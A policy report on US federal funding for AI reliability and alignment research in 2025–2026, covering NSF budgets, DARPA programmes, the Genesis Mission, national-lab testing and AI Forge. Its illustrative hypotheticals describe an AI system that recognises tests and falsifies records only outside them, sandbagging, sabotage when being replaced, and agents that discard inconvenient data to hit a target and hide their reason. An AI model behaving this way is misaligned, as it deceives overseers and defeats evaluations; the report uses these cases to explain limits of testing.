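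After the terminations of 2025, researchers worried whether NSF would honour long grants. In October 2026, following 3,277 public responses, NSF dropped a proposed rule on termination for convenience, which normally lets the government end an agreement even if the other side has done nothing wrong. The decision was conditional because the White House budget office was still working on similar government-wide rules (Granted's *NSF Grants*).

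### The fiscal 2027 budget

The administration requested about $4 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, a 54% cut. On 13 May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion by a vote of 32 to 28. That is 20% below the fiscal 2026 level of $8.75 billion, according to O'Toole's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*.

The House bill would give NSF's research account $6.4 billion, down from $7.18 billion in fiscal 2026. The cut to research could be larger than this difference, because the $6.4 billion would also have to cover STEM education, which the committee wants to move into the same account (AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026)).

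The Senate had not yet acted in late May, according to *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026). As of early November, the government faced another funding deadline on 11 December, more than two months into the fiscal year. It is unclear whether Congress had settled NSF's full-year budget by the end of 2026.

The administration also proposed closing NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. This could affect alignment research, because psychologists and other social scientists study how people judge AI systems, when people trust them and how people make mistakes in supervising them. Computer scientists need that knowledge to improve methods such as RLHF.

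### Do core grants sustain the field, or does other AI spending crowd it out?

The four relevant grants are evidence that NSF's general programmes keep some alignment and interpretability research going regardless of the White House's priorities. Researchers choose their own questions, and a five-year grant that started in July 2026 will run past the end of the current presidential term if Congress keeps funding NSF and the agency does not cancel the grant. The Fabric has also continued despite the change in policy. But $2.4 million is a small amount, and much of it is for improving AI systems rather than finding out whether they are misaligned.

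Others worry that spending on AI in general leaves less for safety. Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the government would put $5 billion into AI for science, drawn from agencies including NSF, even as total research funding fell (Scientific American). This report found $2.4 million in relevant NSF grants. Even if the true figure were ten times that, it would be less than 8% of the $318 million total for the programmes in the table above.

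NSF's fiscal 2026 request shows how general AI spending might displace other research. The administration wanted to cut NSF's budget by 57% but raise its AI spending to $655 million, 3% more than in fiscal 2024, according to NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*. AI's share of the budget would have grown from about 7% to about 17%. Other sciences would have lost the most, and alignment researchers might have gained, because the AI plans included research on explainability and robustness (NSF's *Artificial Intelligence*).

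There is no direct evidence that NSF rejected a safety proposal in order to fund a hub or an institute. A shortage of money is also a poor explanation for the lack of a new safety programme, since another call the size of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would cost about $10 million a year, roughly 0.1% of NSF's fiscal 2026 budget.

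## DARPA and IARPA programmes on reliable AI, 2025 and 2026

DARPA picks a problem, pays several teams to work on it for a few years, and tests their results against targets it set in advance, whereas NSF mostly waits for researchers to propose a question. Besides AI Forge, which grew out of the Action Plan, DARPA has had at least five programmes since 2025 on AI reliability, security and trust. None has misaligned goals as its main subject.

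### AI Quantified

DARPA began looking for teams for AI Quantified (AIQ) in June 2024. People usually test a language model by giving it a set of questions. According to DARPA's programme page, *AIQ*, there is no reason to expect the same answers if someone rewords the questions, let alone uses the model in a real operation. Shafto wrote in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk about the programme, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

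Poor theory has already misled researchers. DARPA cites work that attributes the apparently sudden appearance of some abilities in larger language models to how the tests were scored. For example, if testers mark a long multiplication only as right or wrong, a model that steadily gets more digits correct will seem to jump from failure to success.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the problem into three levels. At the first, researchers use a model's results on some questions to predict its results on similar ones. At the second, they predict performance on whole classes of problems, including those that combine several skills. For example, a team might use separate tests of reading and arithmetic to predict how well a model will solve word problems. At the third, they work out which model design will best handle a given class of problems, ideally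 before anyone trains the model.

One set of teams develops the mathematics and writes software to apply it. A second set checks the predictions on a large scale, and no organization can do both. Kitware, a software company, announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that it had won a $3.7 million contract to lead testing and evaluation, for which it is building a toolkit called MAGNET.

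The tests use models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. DARPA plans to give them some extra training first, presumably so that the theorists cannot fit their methods to the published versions. Shafto's talk was to review the first year's progress, but its abstract contains no results.

### What a guarantee covers

At AIQ's first level, a guarantee starts with theorists predicting a model's score on held-back test questions. DARPA's target is a prediction within 5% of the actual score. For example, a tester with 1,000 questions about repairing army trucks might give the theorists the model's results on 900 and ask them to predict its score on the other 100. If the model scores 80% on those 100, the prediction has to fall between 76% and 84%, taking the 5% as a proportion of the score.

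DARPA also wants proofs about when such predictions will hold, and it lets the teams choose the mathematics. It lists Lipschitz continuity as one option, which limits how much a model's output can change when its input changes slightly. If the limit is tight enough, a model that answers one question correctly would also answer close variations of it correctly.

A simpler guarantee, which AIQ's teams do not have to use, comes from a standard result in statistics called Hoeffding's inequality. With 95% confidence:

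true failure rate ≤ failure rate in the tests + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of independent tests. If the AI system that schedules fuel deliveries for the army enters false records for 0.2% of 10,000 test deliveries, the square root is 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate should be no more than about 1.4%. A million tests with the same error rate would lower that limit to about 0.3%.

The guarantee holds only if the test deliveries are a random sample of the deliveries the system will handle in real use. A system might learn to falsify 10% of its records except when it recognizes a test, perhaps because the test writers used round numbers for fuel quantities. If it recognizes 98% of the tests and falsifies 10% of the records in the remaining 2%, its failure rate in testing will be 0.2%, the same as above. In real use the rate will be 10%, about seven times the supposed maximum.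 Running a million tests would not correct the estimate and would make the army more confident in it.

Statisticians can correct for a difference between test cases and real ones by adding a term called the total variation distance. This is the largest gap between the probability that a test case has some feature and the probability that a real case has it. In the example, 98% of the tests have features the system recognizes as signs of a test. If no real delivery has them, the distance is at least 98 percentage points. Adding that to 1.4% gives a ceiling of more than 99%, which is too high to be useful. The tester may not know she needs the correction, because she has not noticed the round numbers.

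Volkswagen's diesel cars had the same problem in a simpler form. Their software detected the official emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed it. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behavior deliberately, whereas a misaligned AI system might learn something similar without anyone intending it.

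Average performance is also a poor measure of rare failures, even when a system cannot recognize tests. If 10,000 random tests find no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.03%. But a system that sabotages one decision in 20,000 would still have about a 61% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. The army could tolerate one late truck in 20,000, but it would care much more if the one failure came when an officer tried to replace the system. Both failures affect the average equally.

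AIQ's third level might do better, because a theory based on a model's design need not depend on how the model behaves in tests. The programme could also help expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. If a well-tested theory predicted a score of 85% and the model got 60%, researchers would have a reason to investigate, though the theory might be wrong. DARPA does not list sandbagging among the problems it wants AIQ to solve.

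### Security tests for battlefield AI

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) deals with deliberate attacks on AI. In its March 2025 call, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, DARPA sought a red team to test AI in ground vehicles and aircraft under operational conditions. According to DARPA, earlier researchers had mostly attacked AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could inspect the model's inner workings. An enemy seldom has those advantages, and tape that fools a camera in a laboratory might not work on a muddy vehicle at dusk.

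The teams are to survey known attacks, develop the most promising, and combine them into tools for a red team. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists three kinds of attack: corrupting a model's training data, placing patterns on physical objects to deceive the model, and stealing the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also includes tampering with the computer that runs the model.

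DARPA's SABER programme concentrates on discriminative AI, meaning systems that sort inputs into categories, such as a camera system that distinguishes a tank from a truck. DARPA excluded large language models from the programme's scenarios. The defence contractor BAE Systems received an award dated 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026).

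SABER is general trustworthy-AI research that continues the work of GARD, with more emphasis on realistic conditions. Its detailed findings may stay secret because an enemy could use a list of ways to fool American drones. The red team may therefore have found weaknesses even if no results are published.

### Combining learning with logic

DARPA has two programmes that combine machine learning with explicit logic, the older of which is Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). Neural networks are good at recognizing objects in pictures, but the reasoning behind their answers is hard to check. Written rules are easier to check but work poorly in situations their writers did not foresee.

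ANSR's researchers are trying to combine the advantages of neural networks and logical reasoning. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, GovAlpha's copy of DARPA's notice, describes systems that start with some prior knowledge, learn both statistical patterns and logical rules, and revise what they have learned. For example, a drone looking for a missing convoy might start with a map and the rule that trucks usually stay on roads. Its neural network identifies possible trucks, and its logical part rejects one that seems to be in a lake. After a flood, the drone might learn that some roads are closed and change its search.

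The researchers also have to gather evidence that such a system is safe enough for a military task, and demonstrate the system on realistic missions. In Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program*, Alvaro Velasquez, the programme's manager when DARPA chose its teams, described trust as confidence that a system can perform an "underspecified task". This describes the difficulty well, because a commander can't list in advance everything a drone should avoid.

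CLARA applies a similar idea to larger systems made of several AI components. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes two kinds of work. Some teams will develop ways to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from facts and rules. Others will write software libraries that let the components work together. DARPA wants the combined systems to give logical explanations for their conclusions and run efficiently on large problems.

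These explanations could be more reliable than those in the earlier Explainable AI programme. If a system reaches its conclusion by applying rules, the list of those rules is a record of what it computed, but only for the logical part. If the neural network misclassifies a school bus as a missile launcher, the system can apply its rules perfectly and still reach a disastrous conclusion. Both programmes are mainly general trustworthy-AI research, though some of CLARA's work on explanation is close to related methods.

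### In the Moment

DARPA's *In the Moment*, a 2022 call for proposals from the agency's Defense Sciences Office, deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. The main example is battlefield triage, where a medic with too few supplies has to choose whom to treat first and experienced medics may disagree.

Researchers give trusted medics difficult scenarios and identify the attributes that shape their choices, such as their willingness to take risks. Other teams build algorithms they can adjust to match a particular person's attributes. Evaluators then score how closely each algorithm's choices match that person's, and test whether people are more willing to hand decisions to an algorithm that decides as they would.

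DARPA calls this match "alignment", which is closer to the word's meaning in AI safety than its use in most of the misleading NSF grant titles. The programme is a borderline case for related methods because a good measure of the match could help people supervise AI, but DARPA's purpose is to find out when people would delegate decisions. A system with a high score makes the same choices as a medic in the test scenarios but, like the fuel scheduler, could behave differently elsewhere.

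### Newer work on agents and misalignment

DARPA's MATHBAC programme concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Its April 2026 call, *MATHBAC*, covers the mathematics of how agents communicate while making scientific discoveries. DARPA notes that some of these systems can rewrite their own code to improve their performance, but treats this as a source of scientific progress. Better theory might help someone monitor what agents tell one another, but judged by its stated purpose, MATHBAC is capability research and belongs in none of the three groups.

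The clearest reference to misalignment is in a more general call, DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (June 2026). In it, one of the agency's six technical offices seeks trustworthy and understandable AI and wants to "mitigate risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests". A proposal on deceptive language models could fit that goal, and would probably count as direct misalignment research.

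The call stays open until June 2027. Researchers must first submit a short abstract, and only those DARPA invites can send a full proposal. The abstract has to show an understanding of a military mission and "operational realism", so a study of how an agent hides mistakes from a supply officer would fit more easily than a study of deception in general. The call sets aside no money for misalignment, and the office also accepts ideas on cybersecurity and on complex systems such as power grids, so it could spend its whole budget on other topics.

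IARPA's BENGAL programme, which began before 2025, is also general trustworthy-AI research. It deals with weaknesses such as bias, false statements and leaks of sensitive information in language models that intelligence analysts might use. It is unclear what else IARPA has funded on AI security since TrojAI, because the government publishes total national intelligence spending but not the budgets of most intelligence agencies.

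| Programme | Technical question | Timing | Known performers and awards | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Quantified | Can mathematics predict how a generative model will perform on untested cases? | Two 18-month phases, planned to start in January 2025 | Kitware, $3.7 million; other teams | General trustworthy-AI research |
| SABER | Which attacks on battlefield AI work in real operations? | Call in March 2025 | BAE Systems, amount unclear | General trustworthy-AI research |
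| ANSR | Can systems that combine learning with logic be shown to be safe? | Began before 2025 | Several teams, amounts unclear | General trustworthy-AI research |
| CLARA | Can large systems of AI components explain and verify their conclusions? | Unclear | Unclear | General trustworthy-AI research, partly close to related methods |
| In the Moment | Can AI make hard decisions as a trusted person would? | Call in 2022 | Unclear | Related methods (borderline) |
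| MATHBAC | How should AI agents communicate when doing science? | Call in April 2026 | Unclear | None of the three |

### Shared methods, different threats

The best reason to think that defence research helps with misalignment is that some safeguards work whatever caused the bad behaviour. For example, a flight computer programmed to reject any drone route over a hospital would do so whether an enemy had hacked the navigation model, the model had made a mistake, or it had learned a goal that favours that route. ANSR and CLARA could make such safeguards more dependable.

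SABER's researchers also practise looking for the worst case instead of the average, which the fuel scheduler's testers failed to do. DARPA told applicants that some experience of red-teaming language models would probably be relevant to SABER. Skills learned on SABER should also carry over, at least partly, to red-teaming language models.

But a defence against outside attackers protects a system's normal behaviour, and misalignment is a fault in that behaviour. If the fuel scheduler has learned to falsify its records, making it more robust would help it keep falsifying them under attack. Security staff also look for signs of interference, such as an altered file or corrupted training data, but a full check could find none, because the scheduler learned its goal during training that its developers had approved.

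Rule-based safeguards can only enforce rules that engineers can state precisely enough for a computer, such as "do not fly over the hospital". Engineers cannot yet state "do not mislead your commander" that precisely. The safeguards also need accurate information, which they will not have if the scheduler falsifies the delivery records.

The objection is strongest for SABER. Researchers worry about deception mainly in language models and agents, which the programme excludes, and a system that can only output "tank" or "truck" has little scope to deceive. AIQ is likely to be more useful, even though its guarantees may not hold for a deceptive model. It covers language models, and DARPA encourages its teams to publish their software under open licences, so alignment researchers could try the methods.

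### What the budget shows

It is unclear how much DARPA spent on each of these programmes in fiscal 2026, or how much it requested for them in fiscal 2027. The agency's justification books normally give amounts for individual unclassified programmes. Budget-line totals are much less useful, and a fiscal 2026 reorganization makes them hard to compare over time.

DARPA moved the work in its main basic research budget line to a new line for fiscal 2026. The old line had $293.1 million in fiscal 2025 and a request of zero for fiscal 2026, according to HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*. The new line, described in HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, had a request of $360.5 million. That is 23% more than the old line had in fiscal 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the new line also absorbed work from other basic research lines.

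Mathematics and computer science make up the largest part of the new budget line, which also funds microelectronics, materials and medical research. HigherGov's summary mentions "AI assurance" and "trusted algorithmic decision-making", the second of which is probably the In the Moment programme, but gives no amount for either. Counting the whole $360.5 million as spending on reliable AI would overstate it, since some of the money is for treating infections and developing safer anaesthesia for use in the field.

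According to DARPA, Congress provided the agency with $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $5.039 billion for fiscal 2027. That would be an increase of $717 million, or 17%, in contrast to the deep cut proposed for NSF. Even a small part of the increase would pay for a large alignment programme, but the budget total is not evidence that DARPA planned one.

For fiscal 2026, DARPA requested $974 million for a project called DAT-06, which was 56% of its request for advanced technology development, according to Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026). HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* describes the project as classified, and the public budget books do not list what it contains. It could include work on controlling AI systems, but the wider budget line is for military systems, surveillance and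 sensors, so there is no good reason to assume that much of the money relates to misalignment.

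## The Genesis Mission and the national laboratories

In November 2025, President Trump put the Energy Department in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. Within a year the department had announced more than $700 million in awards. Most of the money went to teams that use AI to study subjects other than AI, such as fusion reactors or rainfall, so it mostly falls outside all three groups of AI research. The department's laboratories also test AI systems, usually for accuracy, security or dangerous knowledge.

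### The November 2025 order

In Executive Order 14363, Trump told the Energy Secretary to build the American Science and Security Platform to connect the department's supercomputers with federal scientific data and AI models. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for foundation models, large models that scientists can adapt to many tasks. It also calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, including some that direct robotic laboratories.

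Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, told Congress in December 2025 that the laboratories already had workflows in which a scientist asks a question and software books time on a supercomputer, analyses the results and triggers an experiment (FedScoop, *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*). The software may therefore make several decisions before anyone looks at a result.

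The order's detailed security rules require the department to protect classified information, secure its supply chains, meet federal cybersecurity standards and vet the platform's users. These rules mainly defend against spies and hackers. An AI agent working for an approved scientist would already have access to the platform, so vetting the scientist would not stop the agent from misusing that access.

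Members of Congress asked Gil about the dangers of agents with no limits on their actions and of adversaries copying the mission's models. He promised "a tremendous amount to protect what we're creating", but said the only way he could see the mission failing was by moving too slowly.

The order's "Evaluation and Reporting" section covers evaluation of the programme, not its AI models. The Energy Secretary has to report each year on the platform's status, users, scientific results and partnerships with companies, but not on how often the models were wrong or whether an agent exceeded its instructions. The order does not mention interpretability, AI safety or misaligned goals.

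The Genesis Mission order could easily have included interpretability. In it, Trump told the Department of Energy to choose research challenges consistent with a White House memorandum of 23 September 2025, apparently the budget memo in which Vought and Kratsios had made interpretability and controllability priorities. The order names six subjects from the memorandum, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, but not interpretability or controllability. The department's 2024 proposal for a similar programme, FASST, had made safe, secure and trustworthy AI models one of its four parts, but Congress never passed the bill to create the programme.

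### From the first awards to 297 projects

The Department of Energy announced the first Genesis Mission awards, worth over $320 million, in December 2025. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reports that part of the money came from the 2025 tax and spending law, which the administration calls the Working Families Tax Cut. Granted AI, a commercial site for grant applicants, reports that the awards included $30 million for a group led by Argonne National Laboratory that builds AI models for specific scientific fields. Another 14 projects were on robotics and automation, and 37 were on datasets and models.

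In March 2026, the Department of Energy invited proposals for smaller research projects. Phase I grants were to pay $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II grants $6 million to $15 million over three years. Applicants could choose from 21 topics, 17 drawn from the mission's scientific challenges and four from needs shared across the mission, according to the department's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026).

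The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Department of Energy’s New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding*. On 22 July, the department selected 278 projects, about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) warns that selection only starts a negotiation and does not commit the department to pay. The July announcement was therefore not yet an obligation in federal budget terms.

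Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that the department gave no total for the 278 awards that day. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that Gil said they would use over $250 million of the department's budget. That figure is plausible because the largest award is $60 million and the other 277, if all are Phase I grants, will cost $139 million to $208 million in total, which would bring the round to $199 million to $268 million.

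The $60 million is for Prometheus, a three-year project led by Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve both the time needed to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running it. That sum is four times the maximum the department had advertised for a Phase II grant, and more than the $49 million that NSF planned or announced for its AI safety programme, the National Deep Inference Fabric and TRAILS combined.

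On 8 October, the department added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six Phase I projects. It counts 297 projects in its first-year portfolio, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026). That is one more than the July and October announcements add up to. UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, citing another outlet, puts the cost of all 297 at $434 million, which fits the other totals.

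| Announced | Amount | What it covers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over $320 million | Computing platform, AI models, robotics and datasets | Energy Department |
| July 2026 | Over $250 million | 278 research projects | Energy Department |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Awards, future calls, datasets and facilities | Federal agencies |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Mostly computing, AI models and expertise | Companies and other partners |
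| October 2026 | $159 million | 12 three-year research projects | Energy Department |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing | 11 technology companies |

Adding these amounts would be misleading because some may overlap and much of the private support is in kind. For example, Google's July contribution was $40 million in cloud credits and tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models.

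### What the $5 billion pledge covers

The $5 billion is a collection of commitments from agencies across the government. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) notes that the mission began without a defined budget, and the July announcement did not set an overall one. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists research awards and funding opportunities among the promised contributions, as well as datasets and research facilities. Some of the datasets and facilities could already exist. The White House gave no breakdown by agency.

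Officials at the summit that day gave some of the amounts, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) and AIP. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. NSF announced more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets prepared for AI. NASA's administrator estimated his agency's share at more than $100 million over the next few years.

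Those amounts come to about $2.1 billion, which leaves more than half of the pledge unexplained. It is unclear whether the pledge includes the Energy Department's $250 million. The largest part, the Defense Department's $1.3 billion, was for a fiscal year that Congress had not yet funded. The $5 billion is therefore better evidence of the administration's priorities than of what laboratories have received.

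The White House listed 18 challenges for the agencies to work on, including childhood cancer, the power grid and the origins of biological threats. None is about making AI systems reliable or keeping them under control, even though several depend on it. In one, the Defense and Energy departments are to use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components.

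### Searching the projects for AI assurance

AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system is dependable enough for a particular use. An assurance project might study interpretability, agent safety, or uncertainty (how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy).

Announcements from laboratories, universities and the trade press describe 41 of the 297 projects, and none of the 41 has AI assurance as its main purpose. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Awards to Accelerate AI Integration Across PNNL Science Mission* lists 16 of them, on subjects such as nuclear waste, geothermal energy and quantum computers. The others are the 12 new Phase II projects, five at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, four at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, and four nuclear projects, including Prometheus.

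The 41 projects are too few to rule out assurance projects elsewhere in the portfolio. Even if they were a random sample, there could be about 20 such projects among the 297. The sample is not random, because a press office is more likely to promote a fusion project than one on error estimates. Some of the other teams probably study uncertainty, which is a routine part of scientific modelling.

One of the 41 projects, Argonne's AI4HPC, comes fairly close to alignment research. It will use AI to write, speed up and verify scientific software for supercomputers, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). Good methods for verifying code would help people check an AI system's work for errors or sabotage. But the project's purpose is better software, so it would count at most as general trustworthy-AI research.

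Every Phase I team must rigorously test whether AI speeds up discovery, improves predictions or produces new insights, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). These tests should expose tools that don't work, but a team could complete them without checking whether an agent followed its instructions.

The mission might still help alignment researchers indirectly. The Department of Energy has begun releasing open-weight AI models for use in science. Anyone can download these models, so interpretability researchers could study them.

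### A correct answer is not proof of an aligned system

Alignment researchers want to know what an AI system was trying to do when it produced an answer, while most scientists who check the system want to know whether the answer is right. One of the Wisconsin projects illustrates this difference because its agents will do much of the work on their own.

Athena Nghiem, a geoscientist, is building a team of AI agents to help recover copper from deposits that are difficult or uneconomical to mine. The agents will read scientific papers, run simulations, compare the results with laboratory and field data, and keep refining their models. She says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (2026) that this will reduce months of work to days.

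Suppose a system like this has 200 laboratory measurements of how much copper dissolves from crushed rock. Its operators ask for a model with an average error below 5%. The agents' best model has an average error of 12%. The agents then label the 60 measurements it fits worst as instrument faults and drop them. The average error on the remaining 140 is 4%, so they report success.

The scientists can check the answer by testing fresh rock samples. If the model's predictions for these are also off by about 12%, they know it is wrong but not yet why. The agents may have misread a maintenance log and concluded that an instrument was broken. Or they may have learned in training that discarding awkward data is an easy way to reach a target. The second explanation is a form of misalignment, because the agents are pursuing a good score instead of an accurate model.

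Changing the agents' instructions might separate the two explanations, but collecting more rock samples would not. The scientists could give the agents the same measurements with a target of 8% instead of 5%. Whether an instrument is broken doesn't depend on the target, so agents that had made an honest mistake should drop about the same measurements under both. If they drop far fewer under the looser target, they are probably choosing what to drop in order to meet it. The scientists could also compare the agents' written explanation with a log of what they did, to see whether they had concealed their real reason.

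The remedy depends on the cause. A misread log can be corrected once, but agents that have learned to discard awkward data will probably do it again at the next mine. They could also pass the ordinary check at a mine with simpler rock. Their first model there might have an error of 4% with all 200 measurements included, and the scientists would see a correct answer even though the agents still tend to discard awkward data.

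In this case, the scientists can test new rock samples. The two kinds of check are harder to separate when agents also produce the evidence people use to judge the answer, as they might in the weapons challenge. If agents design a metal part and also choose which test results go into its certification file, an engineer who reads the file is relying on the agents' goals as well as their accuracy. Independent tests that the agents cannot influence would help with both problems, but they would take up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

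### Testing at the laboratories

The laboratories were testing AI systems before the Genesis Mission began. Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened its Center for AI Security Research in 2023, with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security among its partners. The center studies how attackers can fool or corrupt AI systems, starting with those used in cybersecurity, biometrics, geospatial analysis and nuclear nonproliferation. It does general research on trustworthy AI, mostly on adversarial robustness.

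An agency that runs a language model on its own computers may compress it to save memory. In 2024, a team from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and several universities tested compressed models for problems including toxic language, unfairness, leaks of private information and vulnerability to attack. Storing each parameter in four bits, a quarter of the usual space, did little harm, but using three bits or deleting half of the parameters did much more. A model that passed a safety test at full size may therefore need another test before an agency uses a compressed version.

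Three other laboratories have mostly tested whether a system's answers are right. In 2023, researchers at Pacific Northwest wrote 100 questions about nuclear science, and even the best language model they tested did poorly, though those models are now long out of date. Argonne scientists have proposed a broader method for judging AI research assistants that combines multiple-choice questions, open questions, controlled experiments and observation of scientists using the systems in their work. Sandia's Dakota software, which dates from the 1990s, helps engineers estimate the uncertainty in a simulation. The same mathematics can show how errors in an AI model's predictions affect an engineering decision, although Dakota was not designed for language models.

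Observing scientists at work is probably the most useful of these methods for alignment, because a system may behave differently on a real task than on a test. But researchers would have to record what the system did as well as whether its answer was useful.

### Nuclear and chemical risk in frontier models

The department has an advantage in testing whether AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because a tester has to know which answers are dangerous and most of that knowledge is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began examining Anthropic's models for this risk in 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a program that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The classifier was right 96% of the time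 in preliminary tests. The detailed findings about the models themselves are not public.

The national laboratories also began working with CAISI when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. In November 2024, the institute created a task force to test AI models for national security risks, including nuclear, chemical and biological ones, and ten national laboratories joined. The same month, the Energy and Commerce departments agreed to develop classified tests of chemical and biological risks. CAISI's 2025 mission kept biosecurity and chemical weapons among its main subjects, so the laboratories' expertise remained relevant. It is unclear how many joint tests have taken place since then.

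These tests measure what a model knows and whether it will share that knowledge with a dangerous person, not what goals it has. They are security work, so they belong under general trustworthy-AI research. The laboratories could use the same secure computers and cleared staff to study deception by AI models. Bills proposed in Congress would give the department a permanent role in evaluating advanced AI.

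Judging the safety of the companies' products could be awkward for the department because its own scientists are coming to depend on them. OpenAI and Anthropic were among 24 companies that signed agreements to support the Genesis Mission in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. In October 2026, OpenAI pledged $200 million in tools and computing, and Anthropic pledged $150 million (MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* (2026)). There is no evidence that these ties have affected any test.

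It is unclear how much the department spends on testing AI systems. Granted AI reports that the 2025 tax and spending law gave NNSA $115 million to speed up its work with AI. That money is for using AI, and any share for testing is not listed separately. DARPA excluded the laboratories from AI Forge, so their assurance work has to compete for the department's own money or find a paying customer elsewhere in the government, as Oak Ridge's center has done.

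## AI Forge: the Action Plan's research programme in 2026

DARPA set up AI Forge to carry out the Action Plan's main recommendation on AI research. DARPA and NSF developed the programme, with help from CAISI, to pay university teams for projects of up to one year on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA calls these projects Project Ventures. The programme's guide for applicants discusses misaligned goals and deceptive models much more openly than the Action Plan did. By late November 2026, there was no public sign that any team had received money.

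### From the workshop to the second cycle

DARPA began with a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials agreed on the problems most worth studying. DARPA also spoke to the Action Plan's authors. It has not named the companies, and it mentions no university researchers among the participants, although universities were to do the research.

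On 1 June, DARPA published a list of 15 research challenges and gave universities three weeks to say whether they were interested. The request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), allowed each university one response of up to eight pages, approved by a senior official. Universities had to rank the three subjects by interest, describe their computing facilities and say whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being selected. Individual professors could not reply, so research offices had to collect material from across their campuses, as the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* shows.

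DARPA received nearly 130 responses, which it took as evidence of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. Responding committed a university to very little, so the number is better evidence of interest in the money than of expertise in the subjects. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, but not Stanford or Princeton.

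Riverside Research, a nonprofit defence research organization, runs the competition, and the software company GovSignals operates the website. Granted AI gives 24 August as the application deadline, and a few days later GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* described the first cycle as closed. New cycles are supposed to open about every six months.

In the autumn, the programme published a second list, with nine challenges and a fourth subject, AI assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives the list and calls CAISI by its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name probably results from President Trump's 29 September order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* describes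 the order. The programme promised a schedule for the next cycle on 23 October. A month later, its home page still had the promise but no schedule.

The website showed no active Project Ventures in late August, when the first applications had just arrived. DARPA's programme page listed no awards in late October, and neither did the website's home page in late November. It is unclear whether Riverside signed any agreements in December. Awards may be slow to appear in federal spending records, because universities receive the money as subcontractors and the records may at first show only the government's agreement with Riverside. A 12-month project that started in autumn 2026 would not finish until autumn 2027.

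### The fifteen challenges in the June report

The table sorts the challenges by the purpose DARPA gives for each.

| Subject | Research question in plain terms | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What inside a model causes its decisions, and can researchers use that to predict its behaviour? | Related methods |
| Interpretability | Why did a system fail after many steps, if nobody can see inside it? | Related methods |
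| Interpretability | Can software produce accurate explanations automatically? | Related methods |
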